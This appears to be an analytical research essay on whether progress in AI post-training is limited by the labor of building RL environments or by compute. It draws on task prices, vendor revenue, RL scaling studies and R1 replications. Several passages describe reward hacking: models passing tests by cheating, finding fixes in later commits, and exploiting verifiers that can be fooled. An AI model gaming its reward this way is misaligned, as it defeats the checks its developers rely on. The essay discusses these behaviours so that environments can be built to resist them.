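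The claim that much of the recent progress comes from post-training was strongest for 2025. Post-training accounted for nearly all the visible progress at OpenAI, and the Claude 3.5 to 3.7 models show large gains of the same kind at Anthropic. The evidence for Google is thinner and points more toward pretraining. The claim is still fair in late 2026, since about half of the gain in open models comes from something other than a better base model. But it is no longer defensible to attribute nearly all of OpenAI's progress to post-training, because its pretraining has clearly started to improve again. No lab has published the four-way comparison that would show how much of its own progress comes from post-training.

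If the 52% held everywhere, doubling the rate of gains that don't come from pretraining would raise open models' progress from 13.3 points a year to about 20, a substantial speedup but well short of a doubling.

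## What the labor consists of and how much of it is coding

Premise 2 is that most of the human work in post-training is software work. This can sound true by definition, because environments, verifiers, evaluation harnesses and data pipelines are all software. But post-training also requires people to know how an accountant checks a claim and to notice when a model gets a perfect score by cheating. Faster coding may not reduce the hours this work takes.

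### The steps in making an environment

People who build environments describe roughly eight steps. The example here, an environment for filing expense reports, is invented.

| Step | In the expense-report environment | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the skill | Notice that the model handles simple claims but gets trips in two currencies wrong | Subject expertise |
| Building the setting | Program an imitation of the expense software and fill it with staff, receipts and rules | Coding |
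| Writing prompts | Write the request an employee would send, and attach the receipts | Subject expertise |
| Writing verifiers | Work out the correct claim and program a comparison with it | Coding and subject expertise |
| Solving tasks blind | Have a second accountant do the task without seeing the answer | Quality control |
| Setting difficulty | Run the model many times, count the passes and adjust the task | Quality control |
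| Probing for loopholes | Look for ways to score well without filing a correct claim, then close them | Quality control, with some coding |
| Retiring tasks | Drop the tasks that the model now nearly always solves | Quality control |

Ege Erdil, Mechanize's chief technology officer, recommends choosing a skill by using the model for real work and seeing where it fails. In Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a recorded discussion from 2026, he says that about a year earlier engineers could list exact requirements, such as raising a password box's limit from 8 characters to 16, and test each one. Models now meet such requirements reliably, so a good task must leave something for the model to work out. Finding such tasks takes a feel for what models can do. One researcher told Barber and Denain that someone who uses coding agents very heavily may have a better sense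 of this than an AI researcher.

Building the setting is programming. According to Kourabi and Patel, environment companies hire overseas developers to copy sites such as DoorDash. Others imitate Slack or Gmail and connect several such products, so that a simulated colleague can ask for a change while the model is working. Engineers can't copy everything in detail. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, guests from Prime Intellect, which hosts open environments, discuss which parts of a system to simulate fully and which to replace with a simple stand-in. An expense system might need a realistic approval process but only a basic substitute for the bank.

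Subject experts also help build the setting. Brendan Foody runs Mercor, which supplies labs with expert contractors. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, he divides an environment into worlds, apps and tasks, and gives the example of a legal environment that lawyers from top firms helped build.

Verifiers are mostly code, but the hard part is deciding what to test. Mechanize's staff explain how this goes wrong in tasks scraped from public code. Programmers usually write tests to catch later damage to their own version of a feature, and these tests work poorly on somebody else's version. Some are too strict, such as a test that looks for a new text box by an internal label the task description never mentions, so a good solution that uses a different label fails. Others are too loose and miss faults. For example, if a user selects text in a pop-up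 window and lets go of the mouse outside it, a badly made window will close and lose the text. Few programmers write a test for that, so a model's solution can pass with the fault in place.

Mechanize sells an alternative to scraped tasks, so it has a reason to criticize them, but Reed's point about SWE-bench solutions that human maintainers would reject supports its case.

A blind solve, in which a second person attempts the task from the prompt alone, would catch the problem with the label, but running the original programmer's repair would miss it because the same person wrote the repair and the tests. One founder told Barber and Denain that blind solves matter most for tasks the model never passes, because a success shows that the task is possible.

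Difficulty matters across the whole collection of tasks as well as for each one. Interviewees wanted some tasks that the model has not yet solved, some it solves 5% of the time and some it solves 30% of the time, so that the hardest ones come within reach during training. They also wanted tasks that draw on common skills.

The interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. A model might, for example, find the answer on the web or in a code project's later commits, which already contain the fix. One founder said ruling this out takes many rounds of checking.

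Retiring a task only requires looking at its pass rate, but replacing it requires repeating every step except building the setting. So over several generations of models, the coding happens once, while the expert work and the checking recur.

### Evaluation harnesses and data pipelines

Building the software that runs an evaluation is ordinary engineering, and a lab can use that software for years. Making the test cases takes the same kinds of work as making training tasks. Mechanize's staff say that labs pay more for a test case than for a training task, because researchers base decisions on the scores and need them to have little noise. A lab tests hundreds of model versions that it never releases, and may run each case dozens of times per version to detect a small improvement.

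How much of the work on an evaluation is coding depends heavily on whether a program can judge the result. Mechanize's GBA Eval gives a model 24 hours to write an emulator, a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance games console. The verifier plays back recorded button presses and compares the pictures with those from a perfect reference emulator, so nearly all the labor is engineering. OpenAI's GDPval, as Kourabi and Patel describe it, covers more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations. Software is a minor part of the work there, because experts with an average of 14 years' experience helped write the tasks, and experts judge the results by choosing between the model's work and a professional's.

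Data pipelines are the best case for premise 2. Once engineers have written one, each further coding task it produces needs hardly any human work. SWE-rebench, a public project that turns repairs on GitHub into coding tasks, started with about 450,000 proposed code changes. Its software kept those that fixed a described problem and came with tests, had a language model write installation instructions, and ran the tests before and after each repair. That left 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the total. Another project, SWE-smith, gets more tasks out of each code repository by planting bugs in working code. Kourabi and Patel expect that leading labs combine both methods.

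Some checking remains even here. According to Erdil, the original SWE-bench tried to filter out unfair tests but did not include a full manual review. People later had to check a subset one example at a time to produce SWE-bench Verified.

### What people in the industry report

Barber and Denain published their interviews in early 2026. They spoke with nine people in calls, got written answers from nine more, and had another four check their conclusions. The interviewees are all anonymous, and nobody gave a breakdown of hours. Some sell environments, so they benefit if quality seems hard to achieve. Barber and Denain also warned that the picture might look quite different within a year.

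The interviewees' main difficulty was making more tasks without lowering their quality. One founder called this the number one bottleneck and said that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher at a newer lab had trouble finding people to oversee the contractors, who need motivation and may hand in answers written by a language model. Both described problems of supervision, and neither mentioned a shortage of programmers in the quoted remarks.

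For writing tasks, another founder ranked domain knowledge and expert prompting above machine-learning skills. This is weaker evidence against premise 2 than it may seem, because the founder was comparing them with machine learning, not programming. Barber and Denain say that building environments mostly takes engineering skill, while creating good tasks takes a different skill. How much of the labor is coding therefore depends on how the work is divided between environments and tasks.

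### What the prices suggest

Prices give a rough idea of that split. According to Kourabi and Patel, a copy of a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a high-quality replica of a product as complex as Slack at about $300,000. Several interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, though a very complex software engineering task can occasionally cost $20,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter.

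*The data industry is still immature*, a set of notes on Chinese AI labs, repeats a report of higher spending, over $1 million by Anthropic and OpenAI on a single environment. "A single environment" may mean a large collection of tasks here.

Suppose that a lab orders 200 tasks for one imitation product. The software would then make up this share of the total price:

| | Tasks at $200 each | Tasks at $2,000 each |
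|---|---|---|
| Website copy at $20,000 | 33% | 5% |
| Complex replica at $300,000 | 88% | 43% |

Simple sites probably have cheap tasks and complex replicas expensive ones, so 33% and 43% are the more realistic figures. They fall to 20% and 27% when the lab orders a second batch of 200 tasks for the same software.

These figures measure spending, so they could overstate or understate how much of the work is coding. Counting the verifier programming in the task price as coding would raise coding's share, while excluding the vendor's profit and quality checks from the software price would lower it. Overseas developers also cost less per hour than lawyers, so coding could take up a larger share of the hours than of the money. Still, the figures make it unlikely that writing code is most of the work on a mature set of office tasks.

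The calculation doesn't fit coding tasks, where an environment often holds just one task and costs little to set up. The experts there are programmers, and judging by Mechanize's examples, they seem to spend much of their time thinking of what might break. Premise 2 is therefore closest to the truth for coding environments, although even there "software work" includes much more than typing code.

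### Who does the work

Labs have their own teams for this. Anthropic has advertised jobs on its Environment Scaling team, which builds training environments for new uses of its models. The work includes picking valuable tasks, designing the scoring, and measuring the effect on the model. Team members also manage outside data vendors, work with subject experts on data pipelines and evaluations, and improve the checks that catch reward hacking. Anthropic wants people who like reading through datasets to spot problems and who have strong project management and interpersonal skills. Familiarity with distributed systems is only a bonus. The job is clearly as much about judgment and coordination as about programming, though other teams may write most of the supporting software, and an advertisement doesn't show how people actually spend their time.

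Much of the coordination is with companies that sell environments, and a lab that buys from them replaces some of its coding with supervision. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen of these companies, often as their first customer, and that the work of managing them led it to set technical standards and build a platform for dealing with vendors.

The sellers include more than 35 young companies that specialize in environments, most of which have fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. The older and larger data vendors, such as Surge and Mercor, started by supplying human labelers and experts and have since moved into environments. One founder told Barber and Denain that their main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a project faster than a lab could hire.

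Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from AI model developers. These figures come from a financial document reported on by The Information and relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be roughly $400 million in six months. The contractors include lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates, but also engineers. Besides building environments, they do other work such as judging models' answers.

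Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). Those salaries don't include contractors, who remained by far the largest cost in the first half of the year.

Investors have put a lot of money into this market in 2026. Foody's post announced that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation. In July Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds environments (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). The same month Bespoke Labs raised $40 million to simulate whole companies, including their support tickets and email. Its backers include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

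Some of the recent spending goes to things other than programming. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices where AI agents learn*, reports that Plato will use part of the $16 million it raised in October to pay professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations. Stanciuc also reports that micro1, another training-data company, plans to spend $1 billion on company data to build environments from. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired failed startups just for their private code. Realistic raw material may therefore be scarce regardless of how much labor is available.

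Labs are also taking more of the work in-house. By early 2026 OpenAI was building its own human data team, and xAI had been hiring "AI tutors" since its launch. Doing the work internally avoids the vendors' margins and keeps a lab's training priorities secret. Mercor's margin was about 33% in the second quarter, and 茄子 notes that Mercor's growth could suffer if the big labs bring the work in-house.

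### What is scarce, and whether money can buy it

Engineers look easier to find than experts or managers, at least for ordinary software. Developers will copy a website for about the price of ten expensive tasks, and a lab pays for the copy only once. Experts take a large share of the money but aren't necessarily the binding constraint. Foody says Mercor's network has more than five million experts, and the founder who struggled with quality didn't find experts hard to recruit.

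The evidence of scarcity is strongest for people who can tell whether a task is good and keep many contractors working to that standard. Besiroglu and colleagues would partly disagree, since they want specialists to spend months putting their know-how into an environment, and very few of the five million would be suitable. Hard software engineering tasks occasionally sell for $20,000, which also suggests that some experts are scarce. In both views the shortage is of judgment, which a coding agent doesn't supply just by writing code faster.

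Money is hardly a constraint for a leading lab. Ten thousand tasks at $2,000 each cost $20 million. Exclusive deals cost about four to five times as much as shared ones, which could raise the total to $100 million, or about 0.5% of OpenAI's projected research compute budget for 2026.

More money also buys more labor fairly quickly. Mercor's revenue was about $167 million in June 2026 ($2 billion annualized), compared with an average of $102 million a month over the first half of the year. A company growing this fast isn't short of people to hire, although revenue doesn't show whether quality kept up.

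Good environments take longer to build. Deeptune spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications, and contracts for experts typically last at least a quarter. The lab then has to test what it receives. Exclusive deals are expensive, which suggests that labs value environments their rivals lack, and they can't buy those ready-made. Faster coding would speed up work like Deeptune's, but it would help much less with a quarter spent finding loopholes and correcting contractors' work.

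According to *The data industry is still immature*, Chinese labs find purchased data rather poor, so their researchers spend a lot of time building environments by hand, with help from annotation teams at ByteDance and Alibaba. Researchers' time limits the work at such labs, and a coding agent could free up a good deal of it.

The six largest Chinese labs also spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. That sum covers many kinds of data, and nobody has estimated how much goes to RL environments. Mercor expects demand to grow and plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese model developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

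## How much compute post-training needs

One way to test premise 3, that the pace of progress depends more on good tasks than on compute, is to compare what a lab pays for a task with what it pays to train on it.

### The compute bill for one task

Erdil and colleagues built their $2,400 estimate in August 2025 from the length of a rollout, the number of rollouts and the price of a token. An attempt at a SWE-bench Verified problem ran to about 20,000 tokens, but in their experience the leading labs' training tasks already took about 100,000. Transcripts were growing about fivefold a year, so they projected 500,000 tokens a year later. They assumed 64 rollouts per task and valued a million tokens at $15, the price xAI charged customers for output from its Grok 4 model:

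$$500{,}000 \times 64 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$480$$

That is the cost of using one task in one training run. Labs reuse tasks in research runs and in later models, and five uses cost $2,400 in total.

Erdil and colleagues used the customer price because a lab that trains on its chips can't also use them to sell tokens. This is the right price if customers would have bought all the tokens. For a lab with chips to spare, the right price is its own cost of producing the tokens, which is lower. A reasonable guess is $3 per million, a fifth of the list price. The number of rollouts matters almost as much as the price. Erdil and colleagues attribute their figure of 64 rollouts to DeepSeek's R1 training, but R1-Zero used only 16 per question.

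| Rollouts and token price | One training run | Five uses |
|---|---|---|
| 64 rollouts at $15 per million | $480 | $2,400 |
| 64 rollouts at $3 per million | $96 | $480 |
| 16 rollouts at $15 per million | $120 | $600 |
| 16 rollouts at $3 per million | $24 | $120 |

Even $24 per use is a lot by the standards of early reasoning models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, the run cost $150,000 to $300,000. It drew 32 questions at each of 10,400 steps, so each use of a question cost 45 to 90 cents. Paying $2,000 for a question would have made little sense when it used so little compute. The new tasks use roughly 30 to 1,000 times as much compute per use, because an agent reads files, runs commands and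 tries again.

The estimate omits the compute that updates the weights and the compute that a judging model uses to score attempts. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts the scoring as part of the RL budget, because a model that grades intermediate steps gives more guidance than a single pass or fail but uses more compute. However, models need fewer tokens for the same work as they improve. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. Labs then move on to harder tasks, which offset some of this reduction.

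Most tasks sell for $200 to $2,000. With $2,400 of compute, training on a task costs between 1.2 and 12 times as much as buying it. With $480 of compute, it costs between 0.24 and 2.4 times as much. Labor could therefore be from 8% to 81% of the combined bill, and including a share of the cost of a complicated imitation product would raise that percentage. The per-task figures show that the two costs have become comparable, which they weren't for R1-Zero, but not that compute dominates spending on post-training tasks.

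They are also weak evidence about which input limits post-training. Suppose a lab can buy as many good tasks as it wants at the going price. It will keep buying until the last dollar spent on tasks improves the model as much as the last dollar spent on compute. At that point, a lab that spends ten times as much on compute as on tasks gains ten times as much from 1% more compute as from 1% more tasks. Its spending therefore shows that its post-training is limited by compute.

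The inference fails if vendors can't supply more good tasks at the current price, because an extra task is then worth much more to the lab than it costs. Some founders have trouble making more tasks that meet the required standard, which suggests that this happens.

### Why cheap tasks waste compute

Tasks and compute are complements, so more of one raises the return on the other. A lab that saves money on tasks can lose the savings on compute, because a rollout costs the same whether or not the model learns anything from it.

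As an invented example, suppose that 30% of $100 tasks and 90% of $1,000 tasks teach the model something. If training on each task uses $2,400 of compute over the task's lifetime, a $100 task costs $2,500 in total, or about $8,300 for each one that works. A $1,000 task costs $3,400 in total, or about $3,800 for each one that works. The $1,000 tasks are better value whenever lifetime compute exceeds $350 per task. At R1-Zero's compute cost per question, the $100 tasks would be much better value.

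Erdil and colleagues made a similar argument for their forecast that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task within a year. About halfway through that year, in early 2026, Barber and Denain's interviewees still put the usual maximum at $2,000.

The forecast may underrate screening. A lab can run each task once, drop the ones that the model always passes or always fails, and spend the other four uses only on the rest. This changes the sums considerably:

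| Total cost per task that works | $100 tasks | $1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 of compute, no screening | $8,300 | $3,800 |
| $2,400 of compute, with screening | $3,900 | $3,600 |
| $480 of compute, no screening | $1,900 | $1,600 |
| $480 of compute, with screening | $1,000 | $1,600 |

With screening, the cheap tasks do almost as well as the expensive ones when compute is expensive, and clearly better when compute is cheap. But pass rates only identify dead tasks. If a verifier can be fooled, some rollouts will cheat and pass while others try honestly and fail. The task then looks ideal for training because its scores are mixed, but each use makes the model a little more likely to cheat. Extra compute makes this worse, so screening can't replace good verifiers.

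*CoScale-RL* (2026) describes a procedure that uses better data to make a problem learnable before adding compute for it. It labels every problem as unsolvable at the start. For problems with that label, it collects more worked solutions and fine-tunes the model on them. Once the model solves a problem often enough, the procedure moves that problem into RL and raises the number of rollouts until the model has mastered it.

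### How gains grow with RL compute

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, ran the largest published study of how RL gains depend on compute. They trained a model with eight billion weights on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 others from the same collection. The pass rate $R$ after an amount of compute $C$ followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R = R_0 + (A - R_0) \times \frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

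Here $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling it approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. For ScaleRL, the paper's best recipe, the ceiling was 61% and $B$ was about 2.

Suppose the model starts out passing 21% of the test problems. It passes 41% at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 53% at twice that compute, 59% at four times and 60% at eight times. The first doubling after $C_{\text{mid}}$ adds 12 points and the third adds fewer than 2.

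In these runs, the extra compute went to repeating the same problems. The curve therefore describes a lab that buys chips but no new tasks, and such a lab eventually gains almost nothing from buying more, which fits premise 3. But the study didn't test whether more tasks would have raised the ceiling, and several other changes did raise it. Storing the numbers in the model's final layer more precisely raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison, and longer attempts and larger batches also helped. A much larger model outperformed the small one with a sixth of the RL compute. The precision fix is an example of software work that is worth more than doubling the chips, but it isn't environment labor.

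Khatri and colleagues left a task out of the weight update when every rollout on it got the same score, and permanently retired any task that the model passed at least 90% of the time. Each change raised the performance ceiling when added to a simple recipe. Removing single components from the finished recipe mainly slowed progress, and in most cases hardly changed the ceiling. So selecting tasks well clearly gets more out of the same compute, but may not raise the ceiling much.

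The formula also shows how compute and better tasks complement each other, because it multiplies the distance to the ceiling by the fraction of that distance that compute has covered. If better tasks raised the ceiling from 61% to 81%, going from two to four times $C_{\text{mid}}$ would add 8.5 points instead of 5.6, a gain about 50% larger from the same compute.

The study also casts some doubt on the 64 rollouts in the per-task estimate. Khatri and colleagues tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 rollouts per problem while keeping the total constant, and the curves barely changed. A lab could then use eight rollouts per task and train on eight times as many tasks for the same money, which would increase the number of tasks it needs. Very hard tasks are an exception because they still need many rollouts.

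RL compute looks even less useful in Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), which compares the two graphs OpenAI published with o1. Each covers roughly a hundredfold range of compute. Giving the model 100 times as much compute to answer each question raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much RL raised the score from about 33% to 66%, a line half as steep. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later chart covering o1 and o3 supports this estimate, since 10,000 times as much RL raised the score on a version of the exam from about 26% to 88%.

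Ord extends the comparison to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Other researchers' estimates suggest that matching the gain from one such step takes about 1,000 times as much compute per answer. Ord's ratio implies that getting the same gain from RL takes about a million times as much RL compute.

Scaling up RL was still worthwhile, because labs started with so little of it that large increases barely changed total training compute. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 might have raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute of pretraining alone. This advantage ends once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, because another tenfold increase in RL then multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point in July 2025. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and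 Anthropic were probably not far behind.

Published figures for post-training compute vary widely. R1-Zero's RL used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Khatri and colleagues report that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3 and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the company Digital Applied, relays a disclosure from the coding-tool company Cursor about its Composer 1.5 model. Cursor increased RL twentyfold on the same base model, and post-training then used more compute than the base's pretraining had. This suggests that a lab with a narrow aim and plenty of suitable tasks can use a great deal of compute in post-training.

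Ord's result supports premise 3 less than it first seems to. On the o1 chart, 1% more RL compute adds about 0.07 points on the exam, so 1% more environment labor could add very little and still add more than compute does. But to call post-training labor-limited, we would need to know how many points that labor adds, and nobody has charted this.

Epoch AI doubts the slope itself, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis and Ord had only a few points to read. The slope also depends heavily on the algorithm. ScaleRL's curve rises more than twice as steeply as GRPO's on comparable tests, although those tests used far less compute than o1 or o3. Epoch AI thinks that RL has probably become considerably more efficient since o3, largely through better and more varied tasks and environments, but it hasn't measured this. If it is right, part of the gain attributed to compute in charts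 comparing successive model generations came from better tasks.

According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the gains from RL compute also depend on the base model. The paper uses chess as a small-scale test, with models that first learn from human games and then improve through RL. It cites theoretical work in which RL succeeds only if pretraining has made good answers probable enough, and an earlier experiment in which gains from post-training leveled off as both pretraining and post-training compute grew. A lab with excellent tasks and ample chips can therefore still make little progress if its base model almost never produces a right answer.

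### Compute for testing rewards and data mixtures

After engineers write a new environment or scoring rule, a lab has to test whether training with it improves the model. For example, to learn whether partial credit works better than pass or fail, the lab has to train a model each way and compare the two.

To make such comparisons, Khatri and colleagues first tried each change in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, then repeated the important ones in runs of 16,000. The whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 for its largest run. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, a 16,000-GPU-hour run costs $24,000 to $48,000, though the newer chips they used probably cost more.

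One run of each kind may not settle the question, either. Three identical runs of ScaleRL produced ceilings that varied by about two percentage points in either direction, so a one-point improvement from a new batch of environments would be indistinguishable from noise. Running each version three times would take 96,000 GPU-hours, or $144,000 to $288,000, about the price of 150 to 300 good tasks, and a one-point gain would still be hard to detect.

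Short runs use less compute but can mislead, because some methods that look better with little compute fall behind with more. Fitting a curve to the early part of a run helps by predicting the rest. Khatri and colleagues used the first 8,000 hours of a run to predict the next 8,000, and the first 50,000 hours of their largest run to predict the rest, and the predictions held up well. A lab might also save compute by finding good settings in small runs and extrapolating to larger ones. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) follow simple power laws as compute grows, but it covers RL outside language models, so the result may not carry over.

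Mixtures of tasks are harder to test. With ten kinds of task, trying just a small and a large amount of each would mean testing 1,024 combinations, which would take about 16 million GPU-hours at 16,000 apiece. Researchers therefore use judgment to pick a few. Faster coding gives little direct help here, because an agent could write all 1,024 configuration files in an afternoon, but the lab would still need the GPU time to run them.

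Most of the compute in AI development goes to experiments and other work outside the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending before going public. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The estimates have wide margins of error, and they cover pretraining as well as post-training.

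Given these shares, five uses per task may be too few. If RL followed OpenAI's ratio, research would take about nine times as much compute as final runs. Lifetime compute per task would then cost about $5,000 at the customer price of tokens, or $1,000 at $3 per million tokens. These figures are probably too high, since much research compute goes to work that doesn't involve running tasks.

### Spending on environments and on research compute

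The $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending on environments is about 5% of OpenAI's projected research compute for 2026, but that comparison mixes two companies. It is 24% of Anthropic's own research compute in 2025, which Epoch AI puts at $4.1 billion. That share is too high because the environment plan ran well into 2026, and Anthropic's compute grew very fast in that time.

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its filing for a stock market listing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

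| Comparison | Environments | Compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's plan and OpenAI's projected research compute, 2026 | $1 billion | $19 billion | 5% |
| Anthropic's plan and its research compute, 2025 | $1 billion | $4.1 billion | 24% |
| Nine months of Anthropic's plan and all its compute, January to September 2026 | $0.75 billion | about $19 billion | 4% |

The last row includes the compute that serves Anthropic's customers. If half of the total went to research, the ratio would be about 8%. The environment figure is the least reliable number in the table because it comes from a report of discussions, and Anthropic may have spent much more or much less.

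OpenAI's projection is probably out of date too, because the company's spending sped up sharply in the second half of 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) doesn't report how much of the extra money went to research compute.

Total labor takes a much larger share of research and development spending than environments do. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). About $19 billion of that went to research and development of all kinds, according to a Chinese news report (财联社, 2026, *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元*). The $19 billion projected for research compute in 2026 was about double the 2025 compute figure, so compute would have been roughly half of 2025 research and development spending. Salaries, share awards, data and other costs made up the rest. A lab's researchers are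 expensive, but few of them spend their time building environments.

A $1 billion environment budget spent entirely on tasks would buy 500,000 at $2,000 each or five million at $200. On the per-task figures, using each $2,000 task five times would take roughly $1.2 billion of compute at the customer price of tokens, or $240 million at $3 per million tokens. Using each $200 task five times would take roughly $12 billion or $2.4 billion at the same two prices. The $12 billion is more than Anthropic spent on all compute in the first half of 2026. Cheap tasks usually have shorter rollouts, so their actual compute bill would be smaller, but a lab that spends a fixed budget on many cheap tasks will run short of chips much sooner than one that buys fewer and better ones.

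## What small teams and open projects have reproduced

Outsiders can't change a large lab's supply of chips while holding its tasks fixed, but small teams come close to running that experiment. If a few people with a few hundred GPU-hours bring a model to a level that a large lab reached with far more, then compute wasn't what kept others from that level, which supports premise 3. Many teams tried this in 2025, most by copying DeepSeek's R1. Most of their scores come from the 2024 AIME exam, which is too easy to separate today's leading models. The scores are outdated, but how each team reached them still bears on the premise.

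### What DeepSeek spent on R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 without saying what it had cost to train. The company first gave an estimate that September, in the peer-reviewed version published in *Nature*, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The cost table in *DeepSeek-R1* lists 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for producing fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself. At a rental price of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H800 chip, the 147,000 hours come to $294,000.

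To make R1, the team sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept the correct, readable ones. Annotators rewrote some of these in a more natural style, an older model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. Fine-tuning on a few thousand such examples, followed by another round of RL, produced an intermediate model, which generated most of a new set of 800,000 examples. The team fine-tuned the base model again on that set and finished with 1,700 more steps of RL. The team added rewards based on people's preferences only in the last 400 steps, because longer exposure to them led to reward hacking.

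The $294,000 is the cost of adding reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, a model DeepSeek already had. It excludes salaries, trial runs on a smaller model with 30 billion weights, and the cost of V3 itself. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts V3's cost at about $6 million, while The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports estimates from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. By these estimates, the $294,000 is at most about 5% of what V3 cost.

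The paper also breaks down who did what, which few labs do. Of the 18 core contributors, ten led the work on data, rewards and evaluation for coding, mathematics and other subjects, and six built the software that ran the RL. That supports premise 2 for this kind of training. But the work on environments was light by 2026 standards. It covered about 80,000 questions in mathematics, code, science and logic that a program could mark.

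R1 improved on V3's ordinary chat version much less where DeepSeek had done little RL. It scored 79.8% on the AIME, against V3's 39.2%, but solved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified, against 42.0%. Guo and colleagues attribute the modest coding gain to having little RL data for software engineering. They conclude that the key ingredients are hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute, not large-scale human annotation. People have to build the questions and the verifier, so the conclusion partly supports premise 3, but it gives no reason to think tasks matter more than chips.

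### Reinforcement learning on open base models

The cheapest replication was TinyZero, by Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley. They used RL to train a base model with three billion weights on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to try combinations and check its own work, for under $30 of computing. This showed that the method works at a tiny scale, but Countdown was not a task on which large labs were competing.

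Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), a team of seven, ran the same kind of training on ten open base models in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, using about 8,000 grade-school and competition math problems per model. According to the project's code page, *simpleRL reason*, the models with 7 and 14 billion weights took 16 H100 chips for 15 hours, and the one with 32 billion took 64 chips for a day and a half. That is 240 and about 2,300 GPU-hours, or roughly $500 and $4,600 at $2 per GPU-hour. The largest model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, went from 4.5% to 27.2% on the AIME.

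Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) also worked quickly. In a blog post dated January 25, 2025, they described a first replication on a model with seven billion weights and said they had developed many of the experiments before R1 came out. At least one university group was therefore already close to the method, so knowing the method seems less important than having the means to run it at scale.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, came closer to DeepSeek's level in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. DeepSeek had scored 47.0% on the AIME by applying R1-Zero's method to Qwen2.5-32B. The six researchers reached 48.1% with the same base model and say they needed only a tenth as many training steps.

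But their steps were much bigger. Each one used 64 attempts at each of 128 questions, or 8,192 attempts, while a step in DeepSeek's run used 512. One of their steps therefore included more attempts than ten of DeepSeek's. Over 1,200 steps, their model made nearly ten million attempts, almost twice as many as R1-Zero, though it was a far smaller model. StepFun supplied the computing. The team was small but its compute budget was not, so its success is weak evidence about whether compute was the limit.

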